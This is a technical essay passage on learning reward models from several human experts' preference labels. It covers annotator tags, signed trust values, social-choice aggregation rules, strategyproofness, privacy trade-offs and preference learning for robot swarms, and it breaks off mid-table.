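Linking works best when people have strong preferences. At a gap of 2, linked answers agree 79% of the time, and about 12 linked pairs are enough to put that rate two standard errors above 50%. At a gap of 1, they agree 61% of the time and the program needs about 90 pairs. At a gap of 0.5, they agree 53% of the time and it needs about 1,100. Habits can also look like a preference. If Cara always clicks the left-hand clip when she can't decide, her answers will agree perfectly unless the program swaps the clips' positions. If it shows her the same pair twice in a few minutes, she may repeat the choice she remembers.

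Sometimes it is more useful to tag each session than each person. Ada, who judged by speed on Monday and by safety on Tuesday, agrees with herself 79% of the time within a day, but only 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12) across the two days. A program that compares random pairs of her answers without using the date finds 50% agreement on average and may treat her as indifferent. Session tags would reveal the pattern, while disclosing less about her than a tag that identified her for months.

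### A mistake or a different goal

Linking can show that Ben applies a consistent standard, but not whether he would stand by it. A reversed expert with the designer's goal and a good judge with the opposite goal have identical answer probabilities, with or without tags, as the first comparison of explanations for his label showed. The same symmetry makes the sign of signed trust ambiguous.

Errors short of complete reversal cause the same problem. Suppose Ben has the same goal as Ada, but the camera angle makes every distance look half as long as it is. He will give the same answers as a colleague who sees the distances correctly and wants the robot to keep twice as far away as Ada does. Any error a person makes consistently enough is equivalent to some reward function.

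In Bayesian terms, the labels multiply the odds between the two explanations by 1, so only other evidence can change those odds. If a designer starts out thinking Ben is nine times as likely to want caution as to have misread the instructions, the odds will still be nine to one after a thousand of his answers about the lobby.

One source is reference questions, whose right answers the designer already knows. A crash works well as a reference because everyone in the building wants to avoid one. If Ben avoids it and the gap is 4, the odds that he is cautious rather than reversed rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A disputed question doesn't work, because marking Ben wrong for choosing the careful clip assumes an answer to the question the designer is trying to settle.

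In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used reference questions to check about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. They discarded a worker's labels if the worker's accuracy on a small set of expert-labelled questions was too low. They compared three conditions on a task where a simulated car turns left across traffic. In the first, workers saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The third added the accuracy filter. Each addition raised the workers' accuracy, and in the third condition their labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

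The gain from the examples suggests that some of the original contradictions came from workers misunderstanding the task. But the workers may also have replaced their own idea of good driving with the researchers'. Similarly, the filter removes workers who sincerely prefer another driving style along with those who aren't paying attention.

Asking Ben for his reasons could show whether he misjudges the clips or wants something different from Ada. If he says that the careful clip is slower and leaves more room, and that he prefers it, he has seen the clips correctly but values them differently from Ada. If he says that the careful clip is faster, he has misjudged it. Yuan and colleagues' platform can collect similar information by asking people which of two clips shows more of each of several attributes. For a simulated two-legged walker, these included speed, stride, torso height and how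 human it looked. The trained walker changed its speed and height when the researchers changed the targets during a run. When five people watched three videos made with different settings for human likeness, all five identified the most human-like one and four identified the least. So people can judge attributes well enough to train a controller, although the experiment did not try to distinguish people who misjudged the clips from people with different goals.

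A demonstration would show what Ben does when he isn't choosing between clips. If he steers the robot slowly around visitors, his labels probably reflect his goal. If he hurries it through the lobby and then picks the careful clip, he may have misunderstood the question. Peschl and colleagues recovered a separate reward from each demonstrator in simulation, but a different judge gave the comparisons, so they couldn't check one against the other. Demonstrations have errors too, since someone who finds the joystick difficult may drive slowly without wanting to.

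Declaring Ben's role changes the odds before he answers anything. Knowing that he is responsible for safety makes a cautious goal more likely than a misreading, but it doesn't rule out the misreading. If the designer's guess about those odds was wrong, Ben's answers about the lobby won't correct it.

### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran a large comparison of real and simulated experts in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds they selected 200 pairs of clips for each task, and 50 people judged every pair after reading a description of success. The judges, 2,033 people from 46 countries in all, could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The researchers used the majority's answer as the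 label, and trained other controllers on labels from an error-free simulated expert.

The table gives each controller's reward as a percentage of the reward earned by a controller trained directly on the benchmark's own reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | People, before the last round | Simulated expert, before the last round | People, after it | Simulated expert, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
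| Standing | 59% | 60% | 61% | 96% |
| Walking | 56% | 54% | 80% | 91% |
| Running | 40% | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated experts can reasonably stand in for human experts during much of training, but that people are less able to guide a controller that is already close to the target behaviour.

In the first round, agreement among the 50 people was only slightly better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.1. Everyone judging a task had the same instructions, and the robot was still moving almost at random, so much of the disagreement probably came from clips that were hard to tell apart. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45. Low agreement can therefore reflect the clips more than the people, and the same crowd's apparent reliability can change from round to round.

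The rise in agreement is evidence against the explanation that people simply found the later clips too hard. The most puzzling results are for standing. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, more than on walking or running, yet their labels matched the simulated expert's least often on this task, and their controller fell furthest behind. They may all have missed the same things, or they may have shared an idea of standing well that differs from the benchmark's formula. In the second case, scoring their controller by that formula understates how well it did what they wanted. Ben's labels raised the same problem, but here it involves a whole crowd, and tagging each label with the person who gave it wouldn't resolve it.

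The first round also shows that labels can be useful even when they contradict the formula. The robot had not yet received any feedback, so the researchers could use the same clips for all three tasks and change only the instructions. The majority matched the simulated expert on 75% of the walking labels, 71% of the standing labels and 58% of the running labels. Yet after brief training, the controllers that learned from people were ahead of those that learned from the simulated expert on all three tasks, by 18 percentage points on walking, 12 on standing and 5 on running. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to people calling some pairs equal, which the simulated expert never did. Some of the mismatches were therefore sensible answers about clips that were about equally good.

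They also tried selecting labels by how much people agreed on them, but agreement was a poor guide to which labels to keep. Controllers trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement reached 55% on standing and 56% on walking, compared with 66% and 87% for 100 pairs drawn at random. On running there was little difference, with 108% for the high-agreement pairs and 101% for the random ones. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task. One possible reason the high-agreement pairs didn't help more is that people agree most on obvious pairs, and the reward model can learn what those show from a few examples.

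The crowdsourcing platform kept participants anonymous but counted their answers, an average of 138 per person, so it must have had some way of linking answers from the same person. Metcalf and colleagues analysed the votes on each pair but not the pattern of each person's votes. When a pair splits 25 to 25, we can't tell from their figures whether 50 people were guessing or two groups wanted different things. With that many answers per person, the agreement test might have distinguished the two.

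### Whether a person stays the same

Methods that give each expert one number assume that the number will still apply next week, or on another task. The first round of Metcalf and colleagues' study gives some reason to doubt this. The clips and recruitment method were the same for each task, but the match with the simulated expert differed by 17 percentage points between walking and running. That figure describes majorities, so it doesn't show how much any one person changed. The most direct check would be to have people judge the same pair twice, but the platform didn't allow that.

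*PrefMoE* states that the same annotator may label the same pair differently at different times. It illustrates this with a diagram but doesn't measure how often it happens. The 2019 study that Chhan and colleagues used as a guide for their simulated crowds found that people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. That range could come from steady differences between people, or from people whose accuracy varies from one occasion to another. A fixed trust value for each person suits steady differences but would be misleading for people whose accuracy varies.

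If an expert picks the better clip 88% of the time in one session and 73% in the next, each session needs about 55 comparable questions before the difference reaches two standard errors. Most crowd workers answer fewer than that in one sitting.

### A shared data set and its missing tags

The *Uni-RLHF* labels, which cover 30 tasks, have become a common source of real human judgements for this research, and the results so far are encouraging for pooling. On three simulated driving tasks, controllers trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for those trained on labels computed from a hand-written reward and 70% for those trained on that reward directly. The researchers had carefully designed the reward from eight factors. On the left-turn task, the success rate was 70% with the crowd's labels, and 52% and 53% with the other two methods. In one recorded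 turn, the car trained on the hand-written reward hit a vehicle that had stopped ahead of it, while the car trained on the crowd's labels waited.

These averages come from three runs each, and the labels had already passed the accuracy filter. They show that a program can learn well from many people without knowing who they are, provided somebody first explains the task and removes the workers who don't follow the explanation. Whether tagging each label with the person who gave it would have improved the result remains untested here. The paper describes storing each comparison as two clips and an answer, with no entry for the person.

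In a 2026 paper, Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE with labels from crowds of 10 to 100 annotators. They presumably needed a record of who gave each label to pick out the smaller crowds, but they did not use that record to fit the reward model. Using it might have shown whether the larger crowds had more goals or only made more kinds of error.

The crowd test in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also used these labels. The paper suggests that mixed preferences caused the poor predictions, but doesn't test this. The workers could instead have been noisier than the simulated experts, whose labels were wrong only 5% to 15% of the time. If mixed preferences were the cause, a model with tags should predict a person's remaining answers much better than one without. However, the method normally learns from fewer than 70 labels. If a hundred workers shared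 them equally, most would have given one answer or none, so the tags would link hardly any answers.

Chhan and colleagues complain that public data sets for studying diverse preferences lack annotator identifiers and questions that several people have answered. They cite three collections of judgements about language models and suggest cost as one reason. Identifiers alone are enough to check whether each person is consistent. But if Ada has judged only lobbies and Ben only lifts, it is hard to tell whether they disagree or whether the places differ. Adding random identifiers to published labels would take little work where the records survive, but shared questions have to be planned before anyone starts labelling.

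### An experiment that would settle more of it

The missing comparison would train a learner twice on the same labels from real experts, once with tags showing who gave each label and once without. Forty people could each answer 80 questions a session, in three sessions on different days. At the pace of the contractors in the 2017 study, the labelling would take between 8 and 14 hours for all forty people combined. Every session would include some questions that everybody answers and a few that show crashes. The later sessions would also repeat questions from earlier days with the two clips swapped.

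Some experts would judge by their own preferences. The researchers would tell others to favour speed or caution. They would ask a few which clip needs correcting, then record the chosen clip as the better one. The researchers would then know which experts had a different goal and which had their judgements reversed, and could check whether a program confuses the two groups.

Every method should learn from the same clips at first, because in the usual training loop two reward models would soon lead to different behaviour and different questions. It would then be impossible to tell whether the tags or the questions had caused a difference in results. The comparison also needs a version with the tags shuffled at random among the labels. A model with a separate number or goal for each expert has more parameters than a pooled model, and may fit better for that reason alone. Shuffling keeps the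 extra parameters but breaks the link between each label and the expert who gave it, so only an advantage over the shuffled version would be evidence that tags help. A version with a new tag for each session would show whether it helps to track experts across sessions.

The researchers could score each model by how well it predicts answers it hasn't seen. They could then train a controller on each reward and ask the same 40 people to compare the results without knowing which was which. If the true tags improved the predictions but the experts saw no difference between the robots, the researchers would have learned more about the experts by knowing which answers came from the same expert, but they would not have a better controller.

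## Whose preferences should count, and what identifying people makes possible

Suppose the experiment showed that Ben's labels reflect what he wants, and that a colleague agrees with him. Ada and two others in the post room still want speed, so the designer now knows that the experts are split three to two. More labels would measure the disagreement more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much the minority's preferences should count.

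### When a program turns a minority's votes around

A program with signed trust parameters determines whose preferences count without anyone deciding it. It begins with ordinary pooling, so three experts outweigh two and the learned ranking starts to favour speed. How the program then treats Ben depends on what else it asks him, because he and Ada agree about many things, such as avoiding crashes.

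Suppose the reward model has learned the post room's reward, which scores the fast clip 2 higher than the careful one and an ordinary trip 4 higher than a crash. Ben picks the fast clip 12% of the time and avoids the crash 98% of the time. When Ben's trust value is zero, an average question about the lobby adds (0.50 − 0.12) × 2 = +0.76 to the slope of the loss, and an average question about a crash adds (0.50 − 0.98) × 4 = −1.92. Training moves the trust value against the slope, so it falls below zero if more than about 72% of his questions concern the lobby. The table gives the trust value that best fits his answers.

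| Share of Ben's questions about fast or careful driving | Best-fitting trust | How his vote for the careful clip counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.00 | For speed |
| 90% | −0.42 | For speed |
| 80% | −0.14 | Weakly for speed |
| 50% | 0.25 | Weakly for caution |
| 20% | 0.56 | For caution |

In real training the reward also changes, so the numbers would differ, but the direction depends on the same balance. Ben's views are the same in every row. In the rows with negative trust, the program also reverses his answers about crashes, so each time he rejects a crash, he narrows the gap between a crash and an ordinary trip.

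The training loop tends to lower Ben's trust over time. Once the robot has learned not to crash, new clips seldom show crashes, and the remaining questions are mostly about speed. A rule that picks pairs near 50/50 also favours disputed pairs, at least while the reward model is undecided about them. Ben's trust could therefore start positive and turn negative without any change in how he answers, although the program's older labels would slow this down.

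Hosseini and colleagues can reasonably defend their method because it assumes that there is one true reward. If the designer wants speed, reversing Ben's labels produces the robot the designer asked for. The method goes wrong when somebody applies it to a dispute about the goal, because the result then depends on which experts were recruited. With two experts from the post room and three from safety, the same program would reverse Ada's labels.

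Chhan and colleagues use one calculation for both situations. The weighted vote they borrowed came with a method for detecting a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. They use the word for any minority whose answers consistently differ from the majority's, including people with different goals. Besides learning a reward for each group, they suggest learning a utility function that balances the groups, or letting people set the weights.

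A simpler precaution is to forbid negative trust. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the 2025 method by Czempin and others allows only non-negative expertise and checks its results against a trusted set of labels. The program could then ignore Ben's answers but not reverse them into votes for speed. It would also lose the information in the labels of an expert who really does answer in reverse. Hosseini and colleagues propose letting trust vary with the situation, which would keep the program from reversing Ben's answers about crashes but could still let it reverse his answers about the lobby. If Ben's trust value is negative, the designer could instead talk to him before using it.

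### Three rules, three robots

A designer who accepts that both groups mean what they say needs a rule for combining their preferences. Suppose the experts make no mistakes and have the following utilities.

| Behaviour | Each of three speed experts | Each of two cautious experts | Sum over all five | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Half speed | 4 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
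| Careful | 2 | 7 | 20 | 2 |

Fast driving beats each alternative by three votes to two. Careful driving has the highest sum, and half speed is best for whichever group does worse. These three rules also need different information about the experts.

| Rule | Choice | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Fast | Several people's answers to the same question |
| Pooled reward (Borda count) | Fast | Nothing about who answered |
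| Sum of utilities | Careful | Each expert's utilities, on a common scale |
| Best result for the worse-off group | Half speed | Which answers come from the same person or group |

The first two rules work without an expert index, although a majority vote needs some check that nobody votes twice. The other two generally need the index, because the program has to estimate what each person or group wants before it can add or compare those estimates.

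Designers sometimes switch between the first two rules without noticing. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many developers of language models reduce each question to its majority answer before fitting the reward. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The step may remove noise, but it also discards the size of each minority.

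They also warn about near-copies. In the earlier example, adding a waiting clip changed the Borda winner from fast to careful. Adding a slightly jerky copy of the careful clip would have had the same effect if everybody ranked it just below the original. A partly trained robot produces many near-identical clips, so the number of copies could influence whose goal wins.

### Protecting the group that does worst

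*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on the rule in the last row of the table. The paper starts with a theorem about why a single reward fails. A pooled reward model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how many labels each group supplies. For the earlier 60–40 split between experts like Ada and experts like Ben, it predicts that the fast clip will be chosen 58% of the time, which is 30 percentage points below the speed group's rate and 46 points above the cautious group's. If the speed group were ten times the size of the cautious group, the errors would be 7 and 69 points.

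The theorem shows that this error carries over to the trained model. A group loses at least some minimum reward compared with a model trained for that group alone, and this minimum rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The last step of the printed proof seems to leave out a square, and restoring it would make the minimum smaller but still positive.

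Much of the loss in what Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result comes from sharing one model, not from learning one reward. If Ada and Ben want opposite things, no single robot can serve both of them as well as a personal robot for each would. The max–min rule changes how the experts share the loss.

Their method needs an expert index and a chosen number of groups:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
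2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes all of that person's answers most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeat step 2 until the groups stop changing.
4. Find the group that gets the lowest reward from the current controller, and train the controller on that group's reward for one update.
5. Repeat step 4, switching groups whenever another one falls behind.

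A penalty also keeps the language model close to its starting point.

A small test used simulated labels, 80% based on a preference for film reviews with a positive tone and 20% on a preference for short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max–min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted.

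In a larger test, GPT-4 played the annotators. One group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's preferences correctly.

| Majority to minority | Overall | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 69% | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 61% | 73% | 49% |
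| 6:1 | 59% | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 57% | 72% | 42% |

At a ratio of 2:1, the reward model was already no better than chance for the minority. The clustering step had grouped every simulated person correctly by its fourth round. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The max–min model won 57.5% of the comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A single-reward model trained on the 10:1 data won 55% and 45%.

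However, the max–min method seems to have learned from evenly split groups, so the fairer comparison is with the single reward trained on a 1:1 split, which won 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are uncertain, and the results don't show whether the clustering would find a group that supplied a tenth of the labels. Chakraborty and colleagues also briefly describe a vehicle on a grid delivering goods to two groups. When trained on one group's preferences, the vehicle served that group, and with the max–min rule it took a route that served both.

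The rule's choice does not depend on how many people are in each group. With the utilities in the earlier table, it would still choose half speed if 99 experts wanted speed and one wanted caution.

### The case for social choice theory

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should take their rules for combining people's judgements from social choice theory, the field that already studies such rules. In an example with 23 voters and three options, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs each put a different option first. Any pipeline with several judges uses some such rule, so they want developers to choose it openly.

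The theory also shows which requirements conflict. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If a rule must handle any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank two options without regard to how people rank a third, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual solution is to let people's rankings of a third option affect the result, as the Borda count does.

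One proposal has each member of a jury rank the same outputs, then combines the rankings by a stated rule before fitting the reward. Another trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an output, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of everyone affected. For the delivery robot, that sample should include visitors, who meet it in the lobby but answer no questions.

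Social choice theory doesn't determine which rule to use, and Conitzer and colleagues leave legal and political questions to further work. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward's good properties may be lost in training. A controller trained hard on a reward that scores fast driving slightly higher may drive fast every time, even if the vote was almost even.

A standard requirement called anonymity holds if two voters can swap ballots without changing the result. Conitzer and colleagues note that giving experienced evaluators extra weight would violate it. Signed trust satisfies it, because the trust value depends on the answers and not on who gave them. If Ada and Ben swapped all their labels, the program would reverse Ada's labels instead of Ben's. Anonymity therefore still allows a program to discount Ben because of his answers, though not because of his identity.

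### Experts who exaggerate

The rules so far assume honest answers. Suppose three experts want the robot to travel at 2, 4 and 9 kilometres an hour, and the designer averages their requests to get 5. If the third expert asks for 21 instead, the average becomes (2 + 4 + 21)/3 = 9, the speed that expert wanted. The others can retaliate by asking for impossibly low speeds.

The median, or middle request, is 4, and it stays at 4 if the third expert asks for 21 or 2,100. Asking for less than 4 could only lower it, which the third expert doesn't want. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point with ratings from 0 to 10, citing a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin. An evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3, while two others give it 6, can pull the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Under the median, people can't gain by misreporting if all they want is a result close to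 their own number.

This protection disadvantages minorities. If three experts want 6 kilometres an hour and two want 2, the average is 4.4 but the median is 6. The median stays at 6 whether the two exaggerate or really do care more than the other three.

Protecting the worst-off group also gives experts a reason to lie. In the table of utilities, the max–min rule chose half speed, which is worth 3 to each cautious expert. If they claimed it was worth only 1, the rule would choose careful driving, which is worth 7 to them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that experts can manipulate both *MaxMin-RLHF* and a method that maximises average utility.

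In their model, each of k labellers has a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and distance from people. Each labeller receives a fixed set of n comparisons and may answer as if they had different weights, to get a controller that scores well on their true reward. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering falsely, whatever the others do.

One of their examples fits the delivery robot. Ada cares only about speed and Ben only about safety. Half speed scores 1/2 on both, and fast driving scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on safety. If both answer honestly, half speed has the higher total, 1 against 3/4, so the program chooses it and Ada gets 1/2. If Ada answers as if she disliked safety as much as she likes speed, her false weight on safety cancels Ben's. The total is then 1/2 for half speed and 3/4 for fast driving, so the program chooses fast driving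 and Ada gets 3/4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of people. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which such a method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Suppose fast driving is worth 1 to Ada and 0 to four others, while half speed is worth just under 1 to all five. A method that always follows Ada picks fast driving, with an average utility of 1/5, when half speed would average just under 1.

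Their own algorithm accepts a small incentive to lie in exchange for a better result:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that person's answers alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that probably contains the true weights.
3. Take the median separately for each feature, for every combination of weights from these regions.
4. Score each possible controller by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it.
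5. Choose the controller with the highest score.

The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many answers from each person halve it. The answers also have to cover all the behaviour a lie might bring about, not only the best behaviour. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for coverage, the loss in average utility is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

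More labellers reduce the first term but raise the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must give four times as many answers to keep the second term constant. This requirement suits a small panel better than a large crowd.

These guarantees rest on two assumptions that may not hold in the lobby. One is that the robot can vary each feature independently of the others. It can't if driving faster always means passing closer, and Ada and Ben disagree about that trade-off. When the robot can vary the features independently and the estimates are exact, the algorithm amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature.

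The first term of the bound also relies on the median approaching the average as labellers join. If three experts give speed a weight of 1 and two give it −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2. Adding more experts in the same proportions would change neither number. The results are theoretical, so they don't show how real experts would behave.

### The case against identifying experts

This algorithm, the max–min method and signed trust need only a random tag for each expert. In a small workplace, though, a tag may not hide anyone's identity. If two of five experts consistently choose careful driving, and two of the five work in safety, their manager can guess whose tags those are. A few hundred answers under Ben's tag also show when he worked, how quickly he answered and how often he changed his mind. A low trust value could end up in his performance review.

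If Ben expects this, he may answer as his manager would. His labels would then agree with the post room's, and the program would find a consensus that doesn't exist. Elections use secret ballots partly to prevent such pressure. A learner that never stores the tag offers similar protection, but it can't tell a cautious expert from a careless one.

Identifying people also lets the designer discount them. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether correcting for people's supposed errors might be abused to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". Signed trust makes this worry more serious, because it can count the feedback for the other side rather than just remove it. Without deleting any labels, a designer who wanted a fast robot could recruit one more person from the post room, add more questions about the lobby and let the program reverse the safety staff's judgements.

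Random tags also can't stop one person from taking part several times. If the expert who wants 9 kilometres an hour registers two extra accounts, the requests become 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 4 to 9. Preventing this requires checking that each tag belongs to a different person, so somebody has to know who the experts are, even if the learner doesn't.

### The case for identifying them

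Conitzer and colleagues want transparency and accountability built into the way developers combine feedback, and some forms of both are impossible without tags. If the robot frightens a visitor, an investigator with tagged labels can find out whether anyone objected to fast passes, and whether the program counted, ignored or reversed those objections. Ben could check his trust value and dispute it. He could also withdraw his labels, which is impossible if the data set doesn't record which ones are his.

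Tags also protect small groups, as the accuracy figures from *MaxMin-RLHF* show. As the split between groups became more uneven, the single reward model's overall accuracy fell. It predicted the majority's preferences better than at an even split, but the minority's much worse. Chakraborty and colleagues could report this only because they knew which group each simulated person belonged to. A designer who saw only the overall accuracy might have blamed careless annotators and ordered more labels.

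That check needs only a group label, such as "safety" or "post room", not names or individual tags. The label would reveal less about Ben if the safety department had thirty people instead of two. But to use group labels, the designer has to know in advance which groups matter. Individual tags can reveal a division nobody expected, for example between people who use the lobby early in the morning and those who cross it at midday.

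## Training a robot swarm from human judgement

Ada and Ben at least agree on which machine they are judging in the lobby, but someone judging a robot swarm may not know which robot their judgement concerns. A swarm is a group of simple robots, usually all running the same controller, whose useful behaviour appears only in the group as a whole. Someone watching can see that half the floor is still unsearched but not know which robot should have turned left. A judgement about a swarm can therefore lack two tags, one for the person who gave it and one for the robot it concerns.

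### A goal that belongs to the group

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, one of the two groups that introduced training from comparisons in 2011, had swarms in mind. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* compared the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony achieves a given task. The engineer knows what the colony should achieve, but a reward function has to score what each ant does, and nobody knows what an ant should do from one moment to the next.

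Demonstrations run into the same difficulty. A person can hardly take the place of one robot in a swarm, with its few sensors and narrow view, and usually doesn't know what that robot should do. Simulation is a poor substitute for real robots, because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots and because real robots of the same model differ slightly from one another.

Preference-based policy learning therefore asks a person only to compare results, in a loop of four steps:

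1. The robots run a new controller while the expert watches.
2. The expert ranks the result against earlier ones.
3. The program updates its estimate of what the expert values.
4. The robots try out variations without the expert, score them by that estimate, and keep one to show next.

### Describing behaviour by what the robots sense

The third step needs a description of each behaviour. The controller's weights are a poor description, because controllers with similar weights can behave very differently. In these experiments the controller was a neural network with 121 weights, and a small change in one of them can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right and end up somewhere else.

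Akrour and colleagues instead used the robot's own log, which records its sensor readings and motor commands at every time step. The program compares each entry with the clusters it has found so far and starts a new cluster if some reading or command differs from every cluster's centre by more than a set amount, ε. It then describes the whole run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster.

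Suppose a robot spends 60% of a run driving across open floor, 30% following a wall and 10% turning in a corner. The program describes the run as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), without anyone having to tell it what a wall is. If a later run includes a fourth kind of situation, the program adds a fourth number, which is zero for all the earlier runs.

The program values a run u by a weighted sum of these shares, w · u, and finds the weights by solving a ranking problem:

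minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ, subject to w · (u_better − u_worse) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for each answer.

For each answer, the preferred run should score at least 1 more than the other. The slack, ξ, is the amount by which the difference falls short of 1, and C sets the penalty for slack. Suppose the expert prefers a run described by (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to the one above. The smallest weights that satisfy this answer without slack are −1.25 for open floor, 0 for walls and 1.25 for corners.

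If a second expert gives the opposite answer about the same two runs, no weights can satisfy both. The two slacks add up to 2 for any score difference between −1 and 1, so the optimum has all weights at zero. As with the Bradley–Terry model, two opposed experts produce the same result as one expert who sees no difference.

The only expert in the tests was a computer program. In the first robot test, a robot with eight infra-red sensors had to cross a maze. The sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so they gave the same readings everywhere far from a wall. With a model of the expert fitted to the robot's log, the robot reached the goal after the expert had judged 39 controllers on average. Without a model, the expert judged every candidate, and the robot needed 140. A model fitted to the network's weights instead of the log did no better than having no model.

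To save human effort, the robot tried ten batches of seven candidates between one showing and the next, so 39 showings required about 2,700 unsupervised runs. That many runs is easy in the simulator these experiments used, but the method was meant to work without a simulator.

The second test was closer to a swarm, with two robots that had the same controller exploring an arena together. The simulated expert counted the areas that either robot explored while the two were close to each other. Most controllers let both robots wander off, so good behaviour was rare at first. The method needed about a tenth as many showings as the search without a model.

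### Choosing what to show next

In the 2011 method, situations the robot had not yet encountered had a weight of zero, so the estimate did not reward finding new ones. Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for runs unlike the earlier ones. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced the bonus with a rule that accounts for how useful the expert's answer will be.

The program considers all the weights that fit the answers so far. For each set of weights, it assumes the expert will keep whichever is better, the new run or the best earlier one. The expected utility of selection is the average value of the run that the expert keeps:

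EUS(u) = average over w of max(w · u, w · u_best).

Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and the best run so far is worth 5 under both. A safe candidate is worth 6 under both, so its expected utility of selection is 6. A risky candidate is worth 9 under the first set and 1 under the second, an average of 5. But under the second set the expert would reject it and keep the earlier run, so its expected utility of selection is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, and the program shows the risky candidate.

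Averaging over every possible set of weights takes too long when a run has hundreds of clusters. APRIL therefore solves the ranking problem twice for each candidate, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had preferred the old one. Each solution represents one of the two groups of weights. APRIL also estimates how likely each answer is from how easily its solution fits the expert's earlier answers. In an artificial test with up to 100 dimensions, this shortcut came close to a much slower calculation that sampled 10,000 sets of weights.

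Akrour and colleagues still gave swarms as their motivation, but neither of their two main tests involved a swarm. In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the simulated expert preferred the run that got there sooner or came closer. In the cancer problem, the program set a patient's drug dose each month for a year. Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and started with an expert's run.

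| Test | Inverse reinforcement learning | APRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Best result after 7 rounds | Catches up after 15 |
| Cancer treatment | Best result in the 2nd round | Catches up after 15 |

Each round gave APRIL one bit of information, which was whether the new run beat the best one so far. A general-purpose search method that used no model of the expert never caught up with APRIL in either test. The results are averages over 101 runs.

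The simulated cancer expert preferred the treatment with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year. This scalarisation gives the two equal weight, but real doctors might weigh them differently. In the last month, raising the dose from the middle of its range to the maximum shrinks a large tumour by 0.6 and raises toxicity by 0.6, apart from random variation, so the simulated expert is indifferent between the two doses. A doctor who gave tumour size twice the weight of toxicity would choose the maximum, and one with the opposite weights would choose the middle dose.

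Two such doctors would also cause a problem for APRIL because it compares each new run only with the best so far. If the doctors take turns, the "best" run may be the favourite of whoever answered last. The method also assumes that some set of weights fits every answer, which is false as soon as the doctors contradict each other on one pair. The same group's later *Programming by Feedback* dealt with wrong answers but still did not record who gave each answer.

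### Labels for single boats

A person watching a swarm may be able to judge individual robots as well as the whole group. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked for judgements of individual robots in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*. In their simulation, five uncrewed boats defended an island against five faster attackers. Training with a hand-written reward had already brought the boats' success rate to 85%, and the feedback was meant to adjust how they defended the island.

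The judge marks each boat in an episode as good or poor. Kim and colleagues sort the possible reasons into three levels: what a boat does by itself, such as leaving its permitted area; what happens between boats, such as a near collision; and how the team responds to its opponents, such as two boats chasing the same attacker. The levels help people organise what they notice but do not affect the training.

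The program then treats every good boat as preferred to every poor boat in the same episode and fits a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs. Three good boats and two poor ones give six comparisons. The controller trains on

task reward + λ × learned reward,

where λ is the weight on the preferences.

The next table compares this approach with labels about the whole team. The first two columns show how often the reward model predicted the preferences correctly. The other columns show results before and after training on labels about single boats.

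| Rule | Team labels | Boat labels | Successful defences | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
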